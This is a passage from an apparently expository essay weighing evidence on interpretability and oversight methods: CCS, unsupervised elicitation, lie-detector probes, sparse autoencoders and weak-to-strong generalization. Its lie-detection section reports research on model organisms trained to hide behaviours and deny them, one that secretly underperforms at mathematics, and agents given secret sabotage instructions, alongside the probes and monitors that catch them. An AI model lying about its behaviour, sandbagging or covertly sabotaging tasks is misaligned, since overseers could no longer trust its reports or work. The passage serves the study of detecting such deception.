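The DeepMind team accept that adding "Banana" and "Shed" was heavy-handed, but reply that nobody using CCS in earnest would know which distractions were in the data. For example, the questions might all begin with either "What" or "Why", or the people who wrote them might share a confusion they haven't noticed. In 2023 this was mostly a plausible guess about the target setting, but so was the opposite assumption, on which the favourable results depended.

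A defender of CCS can't dismiss the critics' results on the grounds that the models were too small. Chinchilla was larger than the models behind the positive results, and the critics got similar results on T5, one of those models. Any objection to small models would apply at least as strongly to the original positive results.

One of the team's own experiments also failed. They expected CCS to sometimes find the beliefs of a simulated person instead of the model's, and they built a dataset of statements linked to mistaken political beliefs to demonstrate this. CCS produced inconsistent and inaccurate probes that didn't match anyone's beliefs in particular. The team thought this might be because the experiment was messy, and most of them still put the probability that they were right at 90% to 95%, with one at 75%. Supporters of CCS could excuse a failure of CCS in the same way. To their credit,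 the critics reported the result and said it had lowered their confidence.

They also argue that the burden of proof lies with the other side, because nobody has shown why a linear probe should find knowledge rather than one of many other features. That seems right for anyone who wants to rely on CCS, since an overseer needs a positive reason to trust a lie detector. But the burden of proof doesn't affect how much an experiment should change anyone's mind, because a result has the same likelihood ratio whoever has to make the case. The team was more than 95% confident that CCS itself was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, but only about 70% confident about the wider family of consistency-based methods, which they had not tested.

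### Unsupervised elicitation after CCS

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which Burns co-authored, describes earlier work, citing the CCS paper, as having studied such methods in "simple toy settings". Here the "toy" label was applied to a favourable result, but only after a better result was available to replace it.

Their method is called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It is not a probe, as it makes no use of activations. Instead it searches for a set of labels that fit together, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The score for a set of labels is

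score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. It is high if the labels follow a single concept the model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem, both labelled correct. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions. ICM starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and then adds or revises one label at a time, usually keeping changes that improve the score.

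Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS on Llama models. For CCS, they used the best layer and the better of the two ways to read its answers.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Identifying common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

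The labels for the first two tasks were the correct answers, but those for the third were the judgements of individual crowd workers, which may be why ICM did better without them. Wen and colleagues suspected the results were too good to be true, though people usually reserve this kind of suspicion for results they dislike. They ran the experiments again with the labels deleted from the data file, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

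Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tested ICM on a task at which models outperform people, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels. This is at least one case of recovering an ability that exceeds the overseers' own, which CCS had not demonstrated. In a larger test, they used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average it matched an assistant trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation* had reported that the unsupervised assistant was better in an earlier version of the experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

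Wen and colleagues built one task that ICM was bound to fail. It consisted of pairs of poems, and the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The task description didn't reveal this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. No unsupervised method could have passed, so the failure isn't evidence against ICM. Success would have suggested that the labels had leaked. The task does illustrate that ICM, like CCS, is limited by which concepts are prominent in the model. ICM fails the poem task because the wanted concept isn't prominent, whereas the failure on the banana test occurs because an unwanted concept is.

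Canavan and colleagues then tested methods on less convenient data. They compared CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting, and probes trained on an easy task with correct labels, and also tried combining methods. They did not run ICM, but included a prompting method that needs less compute and that other work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy.

For their first challenge, they took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and altered one at random. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with the altered solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another dataset used real political statements, which differ in both accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about accuracy, almost every method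 still sorted the statements mainly by political leaning. Nobody had inserted the political leaning, so the objection to "Banana" does not apply here.

Imbalanced data had more mixed effects. Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, where 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on an easy task, which never uses the imbalanced data, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. In the mathematics task, CCS did worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all were wrong, it did about as well as with balanced data, or better, which surprised the researchers.

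The last challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Some methods did well on the mathematics, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them were roughly as confident about the opinions.

Canavan and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations may have been overoptimistic because they used idealized datasets. They also acknowledged that their own mixture of mathematics and politics was unrealistic enough that some methods only distinguished the two datasets, and they warned that a method could pass all their tests and still fail on a real task. Many of their experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model. Results on the malicious commands improved with the 70-billion-parameter model, which is a fair reason to discount some of their negative results, but not those on political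 statements unless larger models are less easily distracted.

### Lie detectors on larger models

Another way to avoid the ambiguities of CCS is to use labelled examples. Researchers can instruct a model to lie about things it knows, train a probe to separate the lies from honest answers, and hope that it will recognize other lies. But the instructed lies are only stand-ins for the lies researchers want to detect.

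Model size makes a large difference to how well probes work. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. On models with more than 7 billion, they were right 70% to 80% of the time, and on versions trained to reason step by step, more than 90%. Anyone who had tested only the smallest models would have concluded that the method fails. Someone who objected that this unfavourable result came from a toy model would have been right, and would have been pointing to a specific difference, model size, that others could check.

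*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many lie-detector probes failed to generalize to a new type of honesty test, even on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The most systematic study is *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When they instructed the models to lie about trivia, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

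They then looked at lies that come from training. They fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. Researchers call such deliberately altered models "model organisms". One had learned to assume that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked, it said it did not know the user's gender.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is in brackets.

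| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Existing probe ("Apollo") | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| New probe using the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the subject model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so this detector had an unfair advantage.

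Cooney and colleagues also examined the evidence in both directions more strictly than most. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. If its belief has changed or it has learned a reflex, there is no lie to detect. In seven families of existing model organisms, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They concluded that both successes and failures on such models are hard to interpret, which applies the same standard to both. They also corrected a favourable result. The Apollo probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. After Cooney and colleagues fixed a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the share of deceptive answers caught was 73.2%.

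Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) made some of Cooney and colleagues' negative results look less conclusive. The researchers assembled about 163,000 labelled transcripts and trained larger probes that could combine information from several layers and many words. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, and one of the larger probes had a median AUROC of 0.91. The earlier probes therefore failed partly because of how researchers had applied them, a problem called under-elicitation. Cooney and colleagues had already suggested that probes reading a single layer might be too limited.

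The larger probes may not be the only reason for the strong result. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler detector, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie. Its median was also 0.91, which suggests that the lies in this test were not very deeply hidden.

Their results on sabotage are more impressive. In one set of simulated office tasks, an AI agent had secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and the probe took far less compute to run. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are largely artificial. This makes the success stronger evidence, because the probes had to generalize from simple conversations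 to long sequences of actions. However, the agents were following explicit instructions to misbehave, which may have made them easier to detect than agents that misbehave without being told to.

The probes reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on one organism, which secretly underperforms at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right and the label wrong, because the model may not have "believed" that it had this goal when they asked. They tested this explanation by adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, and the AUROC rose to 0.93. Testing the explanation was much better than simply dismissing the failure. But if the labels are doubtful for this organism, they could also be doubtful for the organisms on which the probes succeeded, and those successes cannot be the only reason to trust the labels, because the labels were used to measure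 them.

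## Superposition and sparse dictionaries

A probe detects only a property that researchers already have in mind. An overseer would rather have a list of everything a network represents, which could reveal warning signs that nobody had thought to test for. Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to produce such a list. The idea behind them came from networks so small that one can draw their contents on paper.

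### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They made up data in which each input x is a list of n numbers and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a shorter list h, with only m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original:

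h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of learned weights, and each of its columns is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the squared errors as small as possible, counting each feature's errors in proportion to its importance, Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

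In the smallest example, five features have to share two dimensions. If the features are active most of the time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. If the features are usually zero, it stores all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A regular pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Comparing h with the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative numbers, and with slightly larger weights and a negative offset the network can remove the 0.31s as well, so it rebuilds the input exactly. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active. They partly cancel each other, and both overlap with feature 2, which lies between them. With the same weights, the network outputs 0.45 for feature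 2 and zero for everything else. This is a large error, but it adds little to the average error if features 1 and 3 are rarely active together.

Without the ReLU, the network never uses superposition. It stores the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues also found superposition with 80 features in 20 dimensions, and in networks that had to calculate absolute values as well as store features.

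They made modest claims about real networks. They thought the results suggested that superposition may occur in practice, but considered it very unclear what else would generalize. Their intuition was that superposition would carry over, along with the mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, but they were much less sure about the geometric patterns. They also expected superposition to be easy to undo in their toy networks and very difficult to undo in large language models.

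### From planted features to Claude 3 Sonnet

If features overlap, someone who wants to read them has to work out which of many features are active from a much shorter list of numbers. This is possible only because few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder does it in two steps. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and a decoder adds up the entries in those proportions:

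f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one entry in the dictionary. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few entries at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term rewards the autoencoder for finding the network's own features, but researchers hope that using those features to rebuild the activations gives the lowest loss.

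Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested this hope on synthetic activations with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. Since the researchers knew the true features, they could score a dictionary directly. They measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the dictionary entry most similar to it, then averaged the results. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With a suitable λ, the dictionary recovered the true features almost completely, even when it had several times more entries than it needed. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might find a different set of directions that rebuilt the data just as well.

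Sharkey and colleagues also tried the method on a small language model, whose true features they didn't know. They had worked out three indirect signs of success on the synthetic data, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The signs looked quite different on the language model, where dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features. They suggested that their autoencoders might have been too small or insufficiently trained, or that the synthetic data might have been too easy, with too little superposition and no noise. In a later review, one of them strongly suspected insufficient training. The loss also had a flaw, which a reader illustrated with an autoencoder that has one entry and must reproduce the number 2. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the output is 1.5, because a smaller output reduces the penalty on activity.

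A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, got much better results from a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. Nobody knew this model's true features either, and the team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, could not find a satisfactory single measure of success. They therefore collected several kinds of evidence:

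- One of the researchers rated entries and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't even form a hypothesis.
- Rebuilding the activations from the dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. With 131,072 entries and different settings, this rose to 94.5%.
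- One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the entry was active. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar entry.

Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a one-layer model's simple structure makes it more likely that features are directions, so their results might not generalize to deeper ones. They were somewhat reassured that others had found interpretable features in deeper models.

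*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, including one for empathy and one for sarcastic praise. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers set an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

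The setting became more realistic at each step, but only the synthetic experiment could check a dictionary against the true features. Many dictionary entries from Claude 3 Sonnet have a recognizable meaning and affect the model's behaviour, but that doesn't show that they are the units the model uses or that the dictionary is close to complete.

### Tests on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, designing improved versions and releasing dictionaries for every layer of some open models. Some early findings were encouraging. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda found that a single dictionary entry for anger was better than an existing method at making GPT-2 XL, an older language model, produce angry text. Their results for weddings were more mixed.

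In March 2025 the team published negative results on practical tasks and said it would give this research lower priority. It had tried to use dictionary entries to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data, but ordinary linear probes did better.

The task behind this negative result was close to one that AI companies really have, so the experiment was hardly a toy. Under-elicitation is also a less likely explanation, because few people had more experience of training these autoencoders than the team did, or more reason to want them to succeed.

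Earlier evidence suggested that better autoencoders might not produce better explanations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes one improved design that reconstructed activations more accurately than the standard version. In a blinded comparison, people found its entries about as easy to interpret as the standard version's.

Results from an astronomical model were similar to those of DeepMind's test. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries as tools for changing the model's output. All of them beat a random direction of the same size, so they had found real structure in the model. But 13 of the 15 did worse than a direction found by simply subtracting one average activation from another. Changing only the random starting point of training moved a dictionary's score by up to 18.4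 percentage points.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, gives one reply in its title. Harmful intent is a known concept with labelled examples, so researchers can train a probe on it directly and have little need of a dictionary. This is a specific disanalogy, and a fair one if the goal is to find things that nobody has labelled. However, anger is also a known concept, so by the same argument the success with anger should count for less.

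The reply also supports a narrower claim than the one that motivated the research. Elhage and colleagues hoped that listing all of a model's features would let people establish that the model has no mechanism for certain harmful behaviours. A tool that finds some unexpected concepts can be useful, but it can't establish that such a mechanism is absent.

### A synthetic test with 3,200 features

Other negative results came from the kind of data on which the method had first succeeded. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, whose data pair features like colour and shape, the autoencoders in effect learned "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square", whatever the learning rate or the sparsity penalty. The problem largely persisted when 75% of the inputs contained a single feature. This weakens the objection that the autoencoders failed only because data made up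 entirely of combinations contain no information about which directions the experimenters regarded as basic.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a much larger test. They placed 3,200 features at random in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example. They gave four modern kinds of autoencoder ideal settings, including a dictionary of exactly the right size and the right number of active entries. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary entry was above 0.8.

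| | Variation reproduced | Features recovered by TopK | Features recovered by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | about 67% for the other three | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some features much rarer than others | about 71% | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, a design called BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, while TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active entries for every input, recovered nearly all. In the more realistic case, every design found mainly the most common features and missed the rare ones. This is a problem for overseers because the features most worth finding, such as one for deliberate deception, may be rare.

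The features that Sharkey and colleagues recovered in 2022, the success that launched the method, were also random directions in synthetic data. A defender who dismisses the failure because synthetic data are not real activations therefore has to discount that success too, or name a relevant difference between the experiments.

The 2022 data were less crowded than the 2026 data, with two features per dimension rather than 32. That difference defends the method only if real networks are uncrowded too, and its users evidently don't believe they are, since they commonly train dictionaries with 32 or more entries per dimension. The 2022 autoencoder also used the λ penalty, while the 2026 test covered four newer designs. Strictly speaking, the 2022 result still stands, but it offers little reassurance to people who use the newer designs.

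A better objection is that interference between features may make the synthetic test harder than real data. Korznikov and colleagues argue the opposite, that more realistic data could only be harder because their test was simplified. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 add random noise of about √(19/100) = 0.44 to the reading of any one feature, whose own strength is about 1. In Gemma-2-2B, the model they used for their other experiments, activations have 2,304 dimensions. If 160 features were active at once, a typical setting for an autoencoder on this model, the noise would be about √(159/2304) = 0.26. Nobody knows how many features are really active, but the synthetic test could well be noisier. It was still possible to pass, because TopK passed the version with equally common features.

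The critics may have judged favourable and unfavourable toy results by different standards. On real activations, TopK did no better against partly random baselines than the other three designs did. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup, yet they still counted the other designs' failures in that setup as evidence against those designs.

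Their reason for doing so is weak. They compared the designs on real activations using standard metrics, but they argue in the same paper that these metrics can't establish whether an autoencoder has found the true features, so the comparison can't show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also did best when the researchers repeated the test on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, in which features are correlated. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the settings, while the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. The more consistent conclusion is that the choice of design matters a lot, at least on synthetic data.

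Autoencoders trained on data from *SynthSAEBench* show several problems that researchers had already seen in language models, including poor probing results and good reconstructions from bad dictionaries. This is some evidence that such data are informative about real models, so both successes and failures on them should count for more.

### Random networks and partly random dictionaries

Defenders could give up the synthetic evidence and rely on the results from real language models. Those results depend mostly on indirect measures, so it matters whether a bad dictionary would also score well.

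Bricken and colleagues had tested this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of the dictionary entries responded to a single word, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the structure they had found in the trained model did not just reflect the text.

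Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with automated measures and larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Scores for random and trained networks were broadly similar across model sizes and layers. The two findings may be compatible, because an entry that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe and so gets a high interpretability score, but it reveals nothing that the network has learned.

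Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one baseline, they froze the dictionary entries at random directions. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, entries could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, they froze the encoder's directions, which determine when each entry is active.

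They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on several measures. For interpretability, one language model writes a description of an entry, and another uses it to predict which passages activate the entry. For sparse probing, researchers try to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from a single entry. For causal editing, they change a fact inside the model, for example so that it places Paris in Japan, and check that it still says people there speak French.

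The headline results were close. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. In sparse probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and in causal editing the baseline was slightly ahead, at 0.73 against 0.72. But the figures for probing and editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on everything:

| BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B | Variation reproduced | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
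|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen entries | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen entries | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in sparse probing. The trained autoencoders had a statistically significant advantage in about two thirds of the probing and editing comparisons and in all of the reconstruction comparisons.

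These baselines are also less random than they sound. The interpretability test depends on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines, and the baseline that scored 0.87 had a fully trained encoder. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

Soft-frozen entries can also learn quite a lot. An entry that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction it has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when the researchers raised the required similarity with the starting point to 0.95, which limits similarity with a learned direction to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. How far the entries move evidently has little effect on these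 scores.

The sanity checks weaken the favourable evidence without providing much direct evidence that the method fails. They suggest that f, the chance of a good score from a dictionary that has not found the true features, is higher than people had assumed, so the likelihood ratio for a good score is closer to 1. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the autoencoders themselves.

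A dictionary can also score well even when its contents are unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of text. One trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) rebuilt Gemma-2-2B's activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its entries strictly matched entries in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

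If entries become more reproducible with more data, as that increase suggests, a defender could argue that the autoencoders in the sanity checks, which also had 500 million tokens, may have needed more training. Bricken and colleagues used far more data and found that it made features sharper. Anyone with enough computing power can test this specific complaint of under-elicitation. It would also apply to any favourable result that rests on 500 million tokens or fewer.

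Another possible reply is that groups of entries correspond to features even if single entries do not. Ghosh and colleagues mention supporting research in which unstable entries from different training runs fell within the same small sets of directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested the idea by probing with five entries instead of one. The trained autoencoder in the table scored 0.85 and its best baseline 0.80, a gap slightly wider than with one entry but still small. They also point out that people who use dictionaries usually label and adjust entries one at a time. That practice is mistaken if only groups have meaning.

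### A random dictionary that fails

Defenders needed a task on which a bad dictionary does badly. Yang, Meng and colleagues supplied one in October 2026, in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. Their task is to match items that mean the same thing in different formal systems, such as versions of one theorem written for the proof-checking programs Lean and Metamath.

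A language model processes each item, and an existing sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations into a list of active entries. The method gives rarer entries more weight. If an entry is active on df of the N items, its weight is log(N/(1 + df)), or zero if that is negative, so entries active on nearly every item get little or no weight. The method picks the candidate whose weighted list is most similar to the original item's.

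Yang and colleagues also ran the procedure with a random dictionary with the same number of entries and sparsity. On Gemma-2-9B, with rarity weighting for both dictionaries, the learned dictionary beat the random one on all 14 measures. The random dictionary did worse than the model's plain activations on every task.

The table shows some of these results. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct match, so it is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

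| Task | Plain activations | Random dictionary, weighted | Learned dictionary, unweighted | Learned dictionary, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Metamath | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Lean to HOL Light, another proof checker | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Classes in two knowledge databases | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

On the Metamath task, the learned dictionary scored more than four times as high as the random one. Weighting by rarity helps only if a rare entry means something, so entries in the learned dictionary must correspond to something useful. Applying a similar weighting directly to the activations also gave worse results on most tasks.

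Without the weighting, however, the learned dictionary did worse than plain activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. DeepMind likewise found that replacing activations with dictionary entries does not by itself improve results. A similarly sized model trained for retrieval also beat the weighted dictionary on eight rows, mainly in formal mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included those theorems, though they acknowledge that the same could be true of their own model.

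The study doesn't refute the sanity checks, because a completely random dictionary is easier to beat than one whose encoder has trained on 500 million tokens, and Korznikov and colleagues found that a trained encoder helps a lot. Running the matching task with their partly random baselines would be a more direct test. Still, the result undermines the broader suspicion that learned dictionaries are no better than random ones. It also comes from a setting close to the one defenders had asked for, because the method uses no labelled pairs and doesn't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn.

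### Back to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In late 2026, other researchers questioned whether such neurons are typical.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time.

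Anthropic's finding is notable because the company's researchers had developed both the toy model of superposition and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. As recently as July 2025, Olah, Turner and Conerly had used another toy model, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, to study a side effect of superposition that they considered a central obstacle to understanding whole networks.

The original case against neurons also depended partly on a toy model, with one layer and 512 neurons, in which the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. A network that small has to fit a great deal into each neuron, so its neurons may be unusually hard to interpret. Anyone who discounts unfavourable results on dictionaries because they come from small or artificial settings should also discount this result, even though it was one of the main reasons for using dictionaries.

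Even if neurons looked clean, superposition could still be present. A neuron can store two features in one dimension by representing one when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative, as the toy networks do when they place two features in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues also saw many neurons with one primary feature and some weaker secondary ones. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it had a single meaning.

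A neuron that responds to several features does not prove that superposition is present either. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four features that never occur together and each call for a different prediction. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82, if the neuron responds to one feature, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it responds to two. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though the network is not storing extra features in overlapping directions.

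The 90% estimate should be checked in the same way as the dictionaries were. Automated scores for dictionaries were much the same whether or not the network had learned anything, so the check should include counting how many neurons in an untrained network appear to have one main job. Even if nearly all neurons have one main job, they can't replace every dictionary. The sanity checks used activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The residual stream has no neurons of its own and no preferred set of directions, so researchers who want to interpret it still have to find the features' directions in some other way.

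## Weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers use probes and dictionaries to read what a model represents. With weak-to-strong generalization, they try to use those representations without reading them. They hope that a strong model fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels will learn the intended task and not the weaker model's mistakes.

### A small model in the human's place

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise superhuman models before any such models existed, so they moved both roles down the scale. A small language model takes the place of the person, and a large one takes the place of the superhuman model. (Burns was also the lead author of the CCS paper.) The experiment has three steps:

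1. The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels for some task, then use it to label new examples. Its accuracy is the "weak performance".
2. They fine-tune the large model, the "student", on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the "weak-to-strong performance".
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the "strong ceiling", which stands for the best the large model can do.

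The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports results on a set of school science questions. The teacher was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered 64.7% of them correctly. The student, a model with 14 billion parameters, scored 93.4% when trained on correct labels and 77.9% when trained on GPT-2's labels. With GPT-2's labels, it gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points over its teacher, for a PGR of 0.46. A PGR of 0 would mean the student did no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR would mean it did worse.

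Because PGR is a ratio, it can obscure facts that matter to an overseer, such as the student's error rate. The student with a PGR of 0.46 still answered 22% of the questions wrongly. PGR also becomes unstable when teacher and student are close in accuracy. With a better teacher, which was 83.8% accurate, the gap shrank to 9.6 points, so a one-point change in the student's accuracy changed PGR by about 0.10 instead of 0.035.

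The training rewards a student for giving its teacher's answers, so it isn't obvious that the student should beat the teacher. OpenAI's researchers hoped that a large model would already have a good representation of the task from its original training, and would only have to learn from the labels which of its existing abilities to use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) describes one way this could happen. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. Suppose a film review contains the word "wonderful" and also praises the film in subtler ways. The weak model labels it correctly because of the word, and the strong model learns that the subtler praise goes with the same label. The strong model can then classify reviews that contain only subtler praise.

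The OpenAI experiments contain some evidence for this optimistic account. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But the effect depends on stopping training early enough. With unlimited data, a student should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. In practice, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once.

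### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They tested them on 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train a chatbot, so reward modelling was the task closest to practice.

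| Task | PGR from simple fine-tuning | Effect of the most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About half, with GPT-4 as student and a GPT-2-level teacher | Nearly 80%, with a "confidence loss" |
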